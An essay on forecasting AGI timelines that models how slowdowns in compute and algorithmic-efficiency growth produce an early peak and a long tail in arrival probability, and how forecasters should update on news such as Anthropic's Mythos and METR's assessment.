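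Compute kept growing throughout 2026, so none of this shows that a software-only acceleration is under way. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates only if r, the return to research effort in Davidson's 2023 model, is above 1. Davidson points out that researchers usually estimate r from periods when compute was growing, so gains that depend on scale make the estimate too high. Davidson thinks the error is small, but in the invented example of the 2025 and 2026 models, holding compute constant cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating.

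Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The proportional rule is therefore too strict to describe 2026, but it could still be roughly right for a year in which compute stops growing quickly.

### An early peak and a long tail

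A slowdown changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median date. Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 10 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount equally likely. Each order of magnitude gained then adds 10 percentage points to the chance that AGI exists.

Compute now grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and efficiency grows about threefold, or 0.5. Together they add 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. After three years, spending levels off and compute grows only 1.49-fold a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, as chips improve. If efficiency keeps growing at its old pace, the total is 0.67 orders of magnitude a year. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the total is only about 0.3.

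| Years from now | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 60% | 49% | 42% |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 57% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

If both slow, the chance of AGI arriving is 12 percentage points in each of the first three years and 3 points in each year after that. The first three years are the early peak, and the later years are the long tail. The slowdown doesn't change the chance in the first three years, but it moves the median from 4.2 years away to 7.7, and the date by which AGI is 90% likely from 7.5 years away to 21. Each of the first three years is four times as likely as the eighth, so the median of 7.7 years is not the most likely arrival time.

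The tail also affects how a forecaster should update if AGI does not arrive. Three years without AGI would rule out the lowest compute requirements, leaving a range of 3.6 to 10 orders of magnitude more compute than was available at the start. Half of the remaining probability lies within the next 3.2 orders of magnitude, which take almost 11 years at the slower rate. The median would therefore be further away than it was at the start, when it was 7.7 years away.

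Other kinds of dependence move more probability away from the middle. If AGI needs relatively little, AI will start speeding up research before the slowdown, and good returns may persuade investors to postpone the slowdown. If AGI needs a lot, poor returns may bring the slowdown forward. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder has this kind of long tail.

The date of a slowdown is also uncertain, and changing it can affect the forecast more than changing the estimate of what AGI needs. If fast growth lasted five years instead of three in the example, the chance of AGI within five years would rise from 42% to 60%. Averaging over possible slowdown dates would smooth the sharp bend in the forecast but would not remove the tail.

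### News that should change several estimates

How a forecaster should respond to news depends on what caused it. A forecaster who changes only one estimate after each piece of news will often react too little, but one who counts the same news several times, as if it came from independent sources, overreacts.

Todd gives several possible explanations for the jump in scores with Anthropic's Mythos. It could have been noise, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, in which case forecasters should change their forecasts very little. Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would make future progress arrive earlier without raising its long-run rate. Models could have learned general skills for working as agents, which would make further gains on long tasks easier. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, in which case forecasters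 should expect faster progress in methods and, if investors respond, faster growth in compute. Todd doubted this last explanation, but METR's later assessment makes it more plausible.

The table applies the same reasoning to events that could happen in the next few years.

| Event | Growth in compute | Progress in methods | Chance that the approach reaches AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut data-centre plans because customers see little benefit | Lower | Lower, with fewer experiments | Lower |
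| Companies cut the same plans because they can't get electricity | Lower | Lower, with fewer experiments | Unchanged |
| AI speeds up research at several companies, not just Anthropic | Higher, if investors respond | Higher | Higher |
| New text runs short and larger models improve less | Lower, if returns fall | Uncertain: less money, but more reason to look for better methods | Lower, unless synthetic data work |

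According to 央广网, Alibaba recently said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the reason is demand, chips or money can lower their estimate of future compute with some confidence, but has little reason to change their estimate of what AGI needs.

The most informative event would be a year in which one leading company's compute stayed flat while its rivals' kept growing. If the company's methods kept improving at the old rate, the middle column of the earlier table would be a better guide than the last column, and AGI would be 83% likely within ten years instead of 57%. The company would have to show that it hadn't copied its rivals' methods, because they would have used their extra compute to develop them.
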